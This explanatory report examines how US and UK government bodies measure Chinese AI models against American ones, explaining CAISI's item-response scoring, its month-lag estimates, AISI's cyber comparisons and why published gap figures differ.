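# How states judge the capabilities of foreign AI systems, and why perceived parity matters

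## What is being compared, and who compares it

In foreign AI assessment, a government tries to establish what another country's AI systems can do and how they compare with its own. The work resembles the older task of estimating a rival's aircraft and missiles, and some of the same agencies do both. Most of the published evidence concerns the United States and China, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats the contest as a race between those two countries alone. Britain appears in the evidence mainly as a third assessor. The estimates matter because governments act on them, whether or not they are accurate. A government that believes a rival is level or close behind may deter, bargain and regulate differently from one that believes it is years ahead.

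### Models, weights and the trouble with counting

The systems being compared are mostly large general-purpose models, which are programs that write text and computer code, interpret images and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A developer makes one by running a very large body of data through specialised chips while an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve the model's outputs. The finished model is a file of these numbers. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and it may lose that status within months.

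Britain's AI Security Institute calls a model closed-weight if its parameters stay private, so that outsiders can reach it only through an interface the developer controls, and open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify it. Foreign testers can run an open-weight model on their own machines as often as they like, without the developer's permission or knowledge. To test a closed model, they need an account that the developer can shut, and they see only the version the developer chooses to serve, behind any filters it has added. The strongest American models are closed and many of the leading Chinese ones are open, so American and British officials can examine much of what Chinese companies release more thoroughly than Chinese officials can examine the American equivalents.

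Missiles are easier to assess than AI systems. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the yearly public report of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), counts more than 3,000 missiles that threaten the United States and projects more than 16,000 by 2035. It also counts Russia's Arctic icebreakers (42, eight of them nuclear-powered), but its passage on AI contains no counts.

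*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) states that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. A missile occupies a silo, radar can track it in a test flight, and a second one costs roughly as much as the first. A model costs almost nothing to copy, so counting copies is not very informative; their use is limited by the computing power available to run them. A model's performance also depends on how much computing it can use on a problem, which tools it has and how skilfully someone has set it up. Testers use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's full ability, and the same model can look mediocre in one laboratory and formidable in another. Abilities are also uneven. A model may write excellent code and be poor at chemistry,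 and there is no natural unit for adding the two together.

Counting the ingredients is of limited use because the two countries' developers use them differently. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, described some of the differences in written testimony to a US House of Representatives committee in April 2026. Chinese laboratories build models that activate only some of their parameters for each token (a word or fragment of a word), which reduces the computing needed to run them. DeepSeek devised a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of a text to the others, that requires less computing, and its Chinese competitor Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, has its own design that handles up to a million tokens at once with much less computing and memory. An analyst who assumed that a given number of chips yields a given quality of model would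 misjudge all three firms. JPMorganChase sees the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 as an example of this error. Hardware comparisons showed a clear American lead, but the model turned out to be much closer to its American rivals than many had expected.

The capability gap is the difference between what two countries' best AI systems can do. It has no natural unit, so whoever measures it has to choose one, and the choice affects the answer. The main American testing body, for instance, expresses the gap as a lag in months.

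### Three questions that people run together

A claim that a country "leads in AI" can be about the quality of the models it has released, the models it holds but has not released, or how much either adds to its military and national power.

The evidence is best for released models, because people outside the company can test them. Nearly all the familiar scores and rankings cover these models. They describe only what a developer chose to release, as of the release date.

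It is much harder to know what a rival has not released. Every developer has a new model for some time before the public does, and the AI Security Institute tests leading systems during that period under arrangements with the companies. Some models may never be released. Neither the two governments nor the companies have a reason to disclose their progress or difficulties, so outsiders tend to learn where the two countries stand, as JPMorganChase observes, only when a new event reveals it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that American companies also keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret from one another and therefore from their own government, and that the briefings policymakers do get are infrequent and "high-level and sanitized". If so, American officials are comparing a rival's hidden models with a domestic frontier that they also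 see only in part.

National power also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into firms, agencies and armed forces, which can take far longer than building the model. The best model in the world adds nothing to a navy that has not bought it, connected it to its systems and trained people to use it. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, published by the American national security outlet The Cipher Brief, argues that the race will be won "by the fastest military". JPMorganChase counts models and software as one of seven dimensions of competition, alongside policy, hardware, finance, energy, socioeconomic effects, and military and security uses. It judges that Washington has bet on having the most capable models and Beijing on getting good, cheap ones into use everywhere. The bank says its scorecard rests on qualitative judgement, so its verdicts deserve some caution. But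 if its description of the two bets is even roughly right, American and Chinese officials could agree on every test score and still disagree about who is ahead.

Evidence on one of these questions is weak evidence on the others. Someone who draws a conclusion about the military balance from a test score is assuming, without support from the score, that the rival holds nothing better in reserve and that its armed forces can use what it has.

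### Parity, and the belief in it

Two sides are at parity when neither side's systems give it a usable advantage over the other. Their models can score differently on a test and still be at parity if the difference is of no use to a general or a trade minister. Perceived parity is decision-makers' belief that a rival is level or nearly level, whether or not it is.

Perceived parity can differ from actual parity. In an invented example, the best public model in one country, Arden, solves 80 of the 100 problems on a well-known test, and the best in another, Brell, solves 78. Brell's ministers read the scores and conclude that the two countries are level. They are wrong, because a company in Arden has an unreleased model that solves 95, and Arden's navy has spent a year building it into its submarine-hunting systems. Ministers can also fail to perceive parity that exists. If Brell's public model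 solved only 60, Arden's ministers could believe they were comfortably ahead, even if a state laboratory in Brell was secretly running a model as good as any in Arden and both countries' armed forces made equal use of what they had.

Something like the second case happened in 2025, at least for released models. DeepSeek's engineers had done their work before R1 appeared in January, and it was mostly American beliefs about them that changed that month. JPMorganChase blames the earlier misjudgment on an assumption, common in some American circles, that China could imitate but not innovate. Rendall and colleagues expect this kind of disagreement to persist because AI is so hard to measure. They think different governments are likely to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, and that two adversaries might each think the balance favours them.

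### The assessors

The American body with the most explicit instructions to study foreign models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* emphasized evaluating fast-developing systems and finding vulnerabilities and threats in them. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that the order for now defines the new term as the same technologies that federal law already calls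 AI, not as machines smarter than people. The centre's assessments of Chinese models in the summer of 2026 appeared under the name CAISI.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's mandate is to lead evaluations of "U.S. and adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It also looks for backdoors and covert foreign influence in rivals' models. It works with American developers through voluntary agreements, and its evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security are unclassified. It can get secret knowledge from other departments through a taskforce it leads. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of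 Health. The mandate also requires the centre to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards, which is part of the competition it measures. This conflict does not make its measurements wrong, but it is a reason to compare them with someone else's.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) produces some comparisons of AI capabilities, though its mission concerns the risks of advanced AI and doesn't call for ranking countries. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published early on under the institute's first name, argued that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. AISI now reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In 2026 the government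 moved AISI from the science department to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet records. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open with closed models on hacking tasks. The recent open models it names come from Z.ai and DeepSeek, so it also compares China's released models with the frontier.

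Testers can examine only what they can run. The intelligence agencies have the wider job of judging what a rival conceals and intends, and they can draw on intercepted communications and human sources. Congress requires them by law to produce an annual threat assessment. The National Intelligence Council, ODNI's analytical arm, prepares it with all the agencies, and the director presents it to the intelligence committees of both chambers. Tulsi Gabbard (2026) presented the 2026 assessment to the Senate committee on 18 March. The next day, she stressed to the House committee that she was giving the agencies' assessments and not her own opinions (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). Her successor, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group with 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI.

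Legislative committees rely on witnesses rather than their own tests, so their conclusions depend heavily on whom they call. At the April 2026 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Chan gave evidence on original Chinese engineering, while Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute described an "illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities". Both accounts may be accurate, but they lead to different forecasts. If Chinese progress depends mainly on what its companies take from American ones, cutting off that access should widen the gap, but it will do much less if progress depends on their own engineering. A third witness, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, called computing power the most important single input to winning, according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. Committees matter here less for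 their accuracy than for their members' power to write export control laws and vote on funding.

China has counterparts to most of these bodies, though they divide the work differently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tests models and advises the ministry. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state backing, builds models and also runs OpenCompass, a public evaluation platform that has scored American models alongside Chinese ones. Together they cover roughly what CAISI's published tests cover, but only for released models. The armed forces also have research institutes, chiefly the Academy of Military Science, but their judgements are harder for outsiders to see. Some reactions in China do become known abroad. JPMorganChase reports that some people there call Mythos, a model from the American company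 Anthropic with an unusual ability to find software vulnerabilities, a "reverse DeepSeek", meaning that this time an American model surprised China.

### What the 2026 threat assessment says of China

ODNI calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and says that the United States leads in AI innovation, including the design of advanced chips. It calls China "the most capable competitor" and says that China aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. According to ODNI, China is driving adoption at scale at home and abroad, drawing on a large talent pool, extensive datasets, government money and a growing set of foreign partnerships. ODNI also says that Beijing is speeding up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI, and that AI has already influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent wars.

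The 2026 US intelligence threat assessment gives more space to AI than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out, but its judgement on China has changed little. The 2025 edition already described a national strategy to make China the most influential AI power by 2030. Public sources are enough to support this part of the assessment, because China's government published a plan in 2017 with the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

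The passage calls China the most capable competitor but doesn't say whether it is three weeks or three years behind. It does not mention unreleased Chinese models, and it does not use the terms, such as "probably" and "almost certainly", with which the same agencies mark their confidence about missiles and Taiwan. Any finer estimate is presumably in the classified version. Gabbard's prepared statement to the Senate says that wide adoption of AI poses risks even if China "does completely overtake the U.S.", a clause that is not in the written assessment's AI passage. The wording is odd and may be a slip for "does not". As written, the most senior US intelligence official publicly raised the possibility that China would completely overtake the US, without estimating how likely that was.

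## How a government tests a foreign model and expresses the gap in months

The intelligence agencies' public assessment contains no estimate of how far China trails, but CAISI publishes one. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight Chinese model, lagged behind the American frontier by about eight months. The lag is the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. CAISI's published accounts let readers follow most of the steps behind this figure.

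### Getting the model to run properly

CAISI's staff downloaded DeepSeek's publicly released weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. They did not use DeepSeek's own online service. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on a later Chinese model, CAISI cautions that tests run through such services may give different results. A company can also read whatever is sent to its servers, so testing through them would reveal any private questions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are closed, so CAISI has to test them through cloud services.

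Bad configuration can make a downloaded model perform badly. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, including those for the length of text the model can handle and the randomness of its word choice, and let the model reason for as long as its highest setting allows. It then ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got the same result DeepSeek had published. This check is sensible but limited, because GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions and would not reveal a fault that appears only after hours of work with software tools.

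The July report on GLM-5.2 shows how fiddly this stage can be. Z.ai seems to serve its customers a compressed version of the model, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, so CAISI tested that version. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that compression had done little harm. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt written by Z.ai. The prompt is only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, but scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

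For that report, CAISI tested three American models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, with their system-level filters switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. The public gets GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with those filters on. Testing without filters is the right choice for comparing capabilities, but the American scores therefore describe stronger systems than ordinary customers can use.

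### Nine tests and a token budget

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. It had committed to the set beforehand, so it could not pick tests after seeing the results. Two of the nine are held-out benchmarks, whose questions are kept private so that developers cannot train models on them. One is PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. A few outside parties may have seen the semi-private puzzles.

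The table shows the percentage scores of V4 Pro and of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 71 | 39 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) | 74 | 81 | 7 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44 | 78 | 34 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 74 | 79 | 5 |
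| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 96 | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46 | 79 | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 100 | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 99 | 3 |

The models are 33 to 39 points apart on three tests and at most 7 apart on the other six. Those six include three mathematics tests made up of school-competition problems. Both models now solve nearly all of these problems, so the tests barely distinguish them. V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking challenges is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 challenges and inferred its results on the rest.

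In the software and hacking tests, the model works as an agent, repeatedly using a tool, reading the result and reasoning about what to do next. CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent program from Inspect, a testing framework built by Britain's AISI. It also gave every model the same token budget, because a model allowed to work longer usually solves more tasks. The budget was 500,000 weighted tokens for each SWE-Bench Verified task and one million for each task in PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond.

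CAISI weights tokens because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so a plain count would mostly measure repetition. It counts each token the model writes in full, each distinct token it reads at 23%, and all the tokens it reads, including repeats, at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 distinct ones, or 10 million counting repeats. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000, or 469,000, which is nearly the whole SWE-Bench budget. The weights are close to the ratios in some price lists. For GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI charges a sixth as much for fresh input as for output, and a sixtieth as much for input that its servers already hold.

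### From right and wrong answers to one score

An average of these percentages would be enough to compare two models that had taken the same tests. CAISI wanted to place 35 models on one chart, using 16 benchmarks in all, and V4 Pro had taken only nine of them. It therefore borrowed from item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together, from the record of who got what right. CAISI uses the simplest version:

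P(model i solves task j) = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θᵢ (theta) is the ability of model i, and δⱼ (delta) is the difficulty of task j, on the same scale. Nobody can observe either directly. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, x is 0 and the model has a 50% chance of succeeding. That chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty, and 0% as it falls below. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results.

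In this version, if two models are tested on exactly the same tasks, the one with more (weighted) correct answers gets the higher ability score, whether those answers were to easy or hard questions. The difficulties matter when models are tested on different tasks, because they let CAISI put a 2024 model that was not tested on PortBench on the same scale as a 2026 model that was.

Weights are necessary because the benchmarks differ so much in size. SWE-Bench Verified has 489 problems in CAISI's version and OTIS-AIME has 30, so if every task counted equally, the ability score would largely measure how well a model fixes software faults. CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. For the nine tests in the table, this gives a fifth of the total to the hacking challenges, a fifth to ARC-AGI-2 and a tenth to PortBench, so the three tests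 with the widest gaps carry half the weight. A plain average of the nine scores puts GPT-5.5 about 14 points ahead of V4 Pro, and an average taken domain by domain puts it 20 points ahead. Neither weighting is neutral, though CAISI's is simple and public. Giving most of the weight to science would produce a smaller gap from the same results.

PortBench scores a model by the share of hidden checks its program passes, but the formula requires tasks that a model either solves or fails. CAISI does not explain, in the May evaluation or the July appendix, how it fits partial scores into the formula.

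### What 460 points mean

CAISI scores models' abilities on a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±28 points. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999.

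GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro. That is 1.15 times 400, and 10 to the power of 1.15 is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93%. If V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time.

A large difference in ability can produce a moderate difference in average score, because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. This is part of the reason the two models are close on most tests in the table. In an invented test, V4 Pro has a 99% chance of solving each task in the easiest third, a 50% chance in the middle third and a 1% chance in the hardest third, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would have chances of about 99.9%, 93% and 12%, and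 would average about 69%. Just under four fifths of the difference comes from the middle third, since both models solve the easy tasks and usually fail the hard ones.

The rest of the explanation is a weakness in the method. The formula assigns each model a single ability, as if skill at hacking and skill at mathematics rose and fell together. V4 Pro matches GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but gets less than half its score on the hacking challenges, and no single number can describe both results well. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. More elaborate versions give each model several abilities, but they would produce several gaps, which a government that wants one figure for the lag would still have to combine.

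### From points to months

To express the gap in months rather than points, CAISI looked for the American model closest in ability to V4 Pro, which was GPT-5. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the gap of "about 8 months" is the time from then to April. The tests DeepSeek chose would have put V4 Pro level with American models only about two months old.

The lag has to be measured from the first American model to reach the same level. V4 Pro also scored close to GPT-5.4 mini, a newer, small and cheap American model, which got 749. CAISI used that model to compare costs and found V4 Pro cheaper to run on five of seven tests. The similar scores don't shorten the lag, because OpenAI had already reached that level with GPT-5 and was by then selling the same capability at a low price.

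The statistical error can also be expressed in months. If GPT-5 stood at about 800, like V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 some eight months later, the American frontier rose by roughly 57 points a month, and an error of 28 points equals about half a month. If GPT-5's score has an error of similar size, the combined error is about 40 points, or less than three weeks either way. Progress was uneven, and Opus 4.6, at 999 in February 2026, suggests a slower rate of about 33 points a month in the first part of the period. Even at that rate, 28 points equal less than a month. Random error alone could reduce the estimated gap from eight months to seven and a half, but not to two.

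The confidence interval leaves out the larger sources of doubt. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) wrote a guide to the statistics of AI testing for NIST, CAISI's parent body. As NIST explains it, the guide separates a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator can know the first very precisely but the second rather poorly. Even an interval that allowed for other questions like those in PortBench would not allow for the decision to include PortBench at all.

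A small change in performance can also shift the estimated lag by a month. A month of American progress is 57 points, which raises a model's chance of solving an evenly balanced task from 50% to about 58%. A better prompt or a larger budget could plausibly do as much. So a lag of eight months is better read as "more than a few months and less than a year" than as a figure precise enough to distinguish eight months from seven.

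CAISI also estimates the lag from trend lines. Its charts mark a model as frontier if it beat every earlier model from the same country. The July report fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first of the American ones built to reason at length before answering. The horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines is the lag in months. In May, CAISI put this distance at roughly eight months as well. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes the lines on the May chart as moving apart. If the American line is steeper, the lag varies along the lines, and "roughly 8 months" applies to only part of the chart.

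Matching models gives a less smooth measure of the lag, because the lag must be counted from a model's release date. If V4 Pro had scored slightly too low to count as GPT-5's equal, the nearest match would have been an older model, and the lag would have grown by the time between OpenAI's two releases. Trend lines avoid these jumps but assume that progress follows a straight line.

### Britain's shorter route

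In its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, the AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in months without using a combined ability score. It takes an open-weight model, finds the closed model with the most similar results on hacking tasks, and counts the months between their releases. AISI wants this number because it is roughly how long defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare before a capability appears in an open-weight model, where anyone can use it without safeguards.

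The institute uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as breaking encryption or finding a flaw in a website. Eighteen are within reach of a technically minded person with little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens, and got the same results.

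The other tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish on its own. AISI gives the most detail about "The Last Ones", a range with 32 steps and about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, each with up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older.

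AISI bases its headline estimate of 4 to 7 months on these results. V4 Pro's result on the cyber ranges does not really fit that estimate. V4 Pro did worse on "The Last Ones" than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. By AISI's own method, that is a lag of more than seven months. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a model may stall through poor hacking or through an inability to keep a long plan going. Both are fair points, although a government worried about real attacks might care more about whether a model can carry out a long plan than about its separate skills.

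AISI also reports that the gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it appears to have narrowed. The 2025 figures come from internal tests, and AISI gives neither the scores nor the names of the models. The trend is good evidence about open models but somewhat weaker evidence about China, because it is unclear whether all the 2025 models were Chinese, as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, during those months.

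AISI's set-up probably understates what the open models can do, for two reasons. AISI made no special effort to draw out their best performance, and says its results are likely to be slightly low because of this. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, although a full run on a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' list prices. An attacker with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times, and would need only one run to succeed.

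The American centre found that V4 Pro lagged by about eight months across five domains, while the British institute found a lag of five months on narrow hacking tasks and more than seven on long attacks. These results are compatible because they measure different abilities.

### The American series since September 2025

CAISI's first published evaluation of Chinese models, on 30 September 2025, expressed the gap as a share of tasks rather than in months. The evaluation followed an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan and compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Thirteen of these measured performance, and the rest covered matters such as security and censorship. In software engineering and cyber, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three. Commerce Secretary Lutnick summarized the result as "American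 AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A share of tasks gives little support for "far behind", because solving 20% more tasks could reflect a lead of three months or of two years. CAISI also found an American model that matched V3.1's performance at 35% lower cost on average, but seven months later V4 Pro was the cheaper model on most tests.

The next evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month and published the results in December, calling it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On one mathematics test it scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%. CAISI again gave no lag in months. GPT-5 was still ahead overall and was three months old when Kimi K2 Thinking was released,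 so the lag must have been more than three months, but the published table includes no American model that clearly matched Kimi K2 Thinking.

GPT-5's scores in the December table also provide a rough check on the match that CAISI made in May. Four of the tests appear in both rounds, and V4 Pro's scores are higher than GPT-5's on every one:

| Benchmark | GPT-5, December 2025 table | V4 Pro, May 2026 table |
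|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 87 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 | 92 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92 | 97 |

If CAISI's settings were about the same in both rounds, V4 Pro must have done worse on other tests, presumably the hacking challenges, PortBench or ARC-AGI-2, to end up level with GPT-5. On the four shared tests alone, its closest American match would have been a newer model than GPT-5, and the lag would have been shorter than eight months.

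The July evaluation of GLM-5.2 suggests a smaller gap. CAISI found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. In a separate fit for cyber alone, CAISI matched it to Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. AISI also matched it to Opus 4.6 on its narrow tasks. The two bodies share software and work together, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but they used different tasks.

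CAISI changed its set of tests between the two reports, so we can't safely conclude that China gained two months between April and June. The July report drops ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and so no longer covers abstract reasoning. It adds ExploitBench, a hacking test in which a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. GLM-5.2 may well be closer to the frontier than V4 Pro was, but the two Chinese models are often hard to tell apart on the tests that both reports include. On PortBench, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro 44%, each give or take about 5 points.

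On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking and gives no overall score for Moonshot's newest model. As of early October 2026, it seems to be CAISI's latest published evaluation of a Chinese model, so the most recent official American figure for the overall gap describes a model from June. Chinese companies have introduced newer models since June. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), and Alibaba previewed its strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max, in July.

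Trouble inside CAISI may be part of the reason. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that one head of the centre lost the job after four days in April and that his successor resigned in July. He also cited press reports that someone had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments of models, and asked for the justification. Khanna belongs to the opposition and relied on journalists for this claim, so it needs better evidence. His complaint that CAISI no longer publishes results on Chinese censorship and propaganda is easier to check. Both 2025 evaluations contain such results, but the 2026 evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not.

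CAISI said in May that it would release a more in-depth account of its method "in the near future", but it does not appear to have published a separate one. The fullest description so far is in the appendices to the GLM-5.2 report, which add the token weights, the definition of a frontier model and the way CAISI draws its trend lines. The appendices omit the results for each task, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit with different weights to see how much the gap in months would change.

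## Why measures of the same gap disagree

In the autumn of 2026, different publications put the gap between American and Chinese AI at 3%, at six to seven months, at up to nine months, and at 18 points on an index that runs to 100. These figures can all be correct because they compare different models on different tests, one of which covers only hacking.

### Where the autumn figures come from

The 3% comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. According to Mint, its analyst Robert Lea used scores from LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model released in September, got 81.1 and the Anthropic model he compared it with got 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is just under 3% of the higher score. Lea's figure was 15% early in the year and 9% in May, and The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives 6% for June. According to LLM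 Stats, LiveBench covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions, and its makers keep adding new questions so that models cannot have trained on them. It is a reasonable general test, but the 3% is based on this one test and one model from each country, and only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

The six-to-seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks. For general ability, Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Both figures compare open-weight models with closed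 ones, not Chinese models with American ones. In Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

The nine-month figure comes from the headline of a Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026). The article says Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months", which is an upper limit on how far they might fall behind. It also presents Epoch's estimate for hacking as if it were a general one.

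Ahmed's other comparison, 65 against 47, uses the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes rankings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored the 65, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* also lists it at the top. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index combines nine tests and gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. A score of 65 doesn't mean the model solved 65% of the tasks, because the largest office-work test, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating. The company subtracts 500 from that rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1000 by definition, so it earns a quarter of the available marks on that test however many tasks it completes. There is no direct way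 to convert an 18-point difference on the index into months or a share of tasks.

### The choice of tests

CAISI estimated a gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, the model was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. DeepSeek's list leans towards programming and mathematics contests. According to *DeepSeek V4*, a summary by 1011-a, the model scored 93.5 on LiveCodeBench and had a rating on the programming site Codeforces that would place it 23rd among human contestants. DeepSeek also published some poor results, such as a score of 57.9 on a test of factual recall, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6.

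CAISI reproduced the one number it checked from DeepSeek's report. The two estimates differ because CAISI added tests that the report lacked. V4 Pro did much worse than the American models on three of these: the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the PortBench programming test and a set of hacking challenges.

A calculation from independent scores comes out close to DeepSeek's answer, which suggests that the company was not simply flattering its own product. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb used scores from the Artificial Analysis index to find the first closed model to reach each open model's level. For V4 Pro, this was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older.

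Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, which widened the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 from 8 points to 11, although neither model had changed. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points and GPT-5.5 60. After the revision in June, they scored 44 and 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

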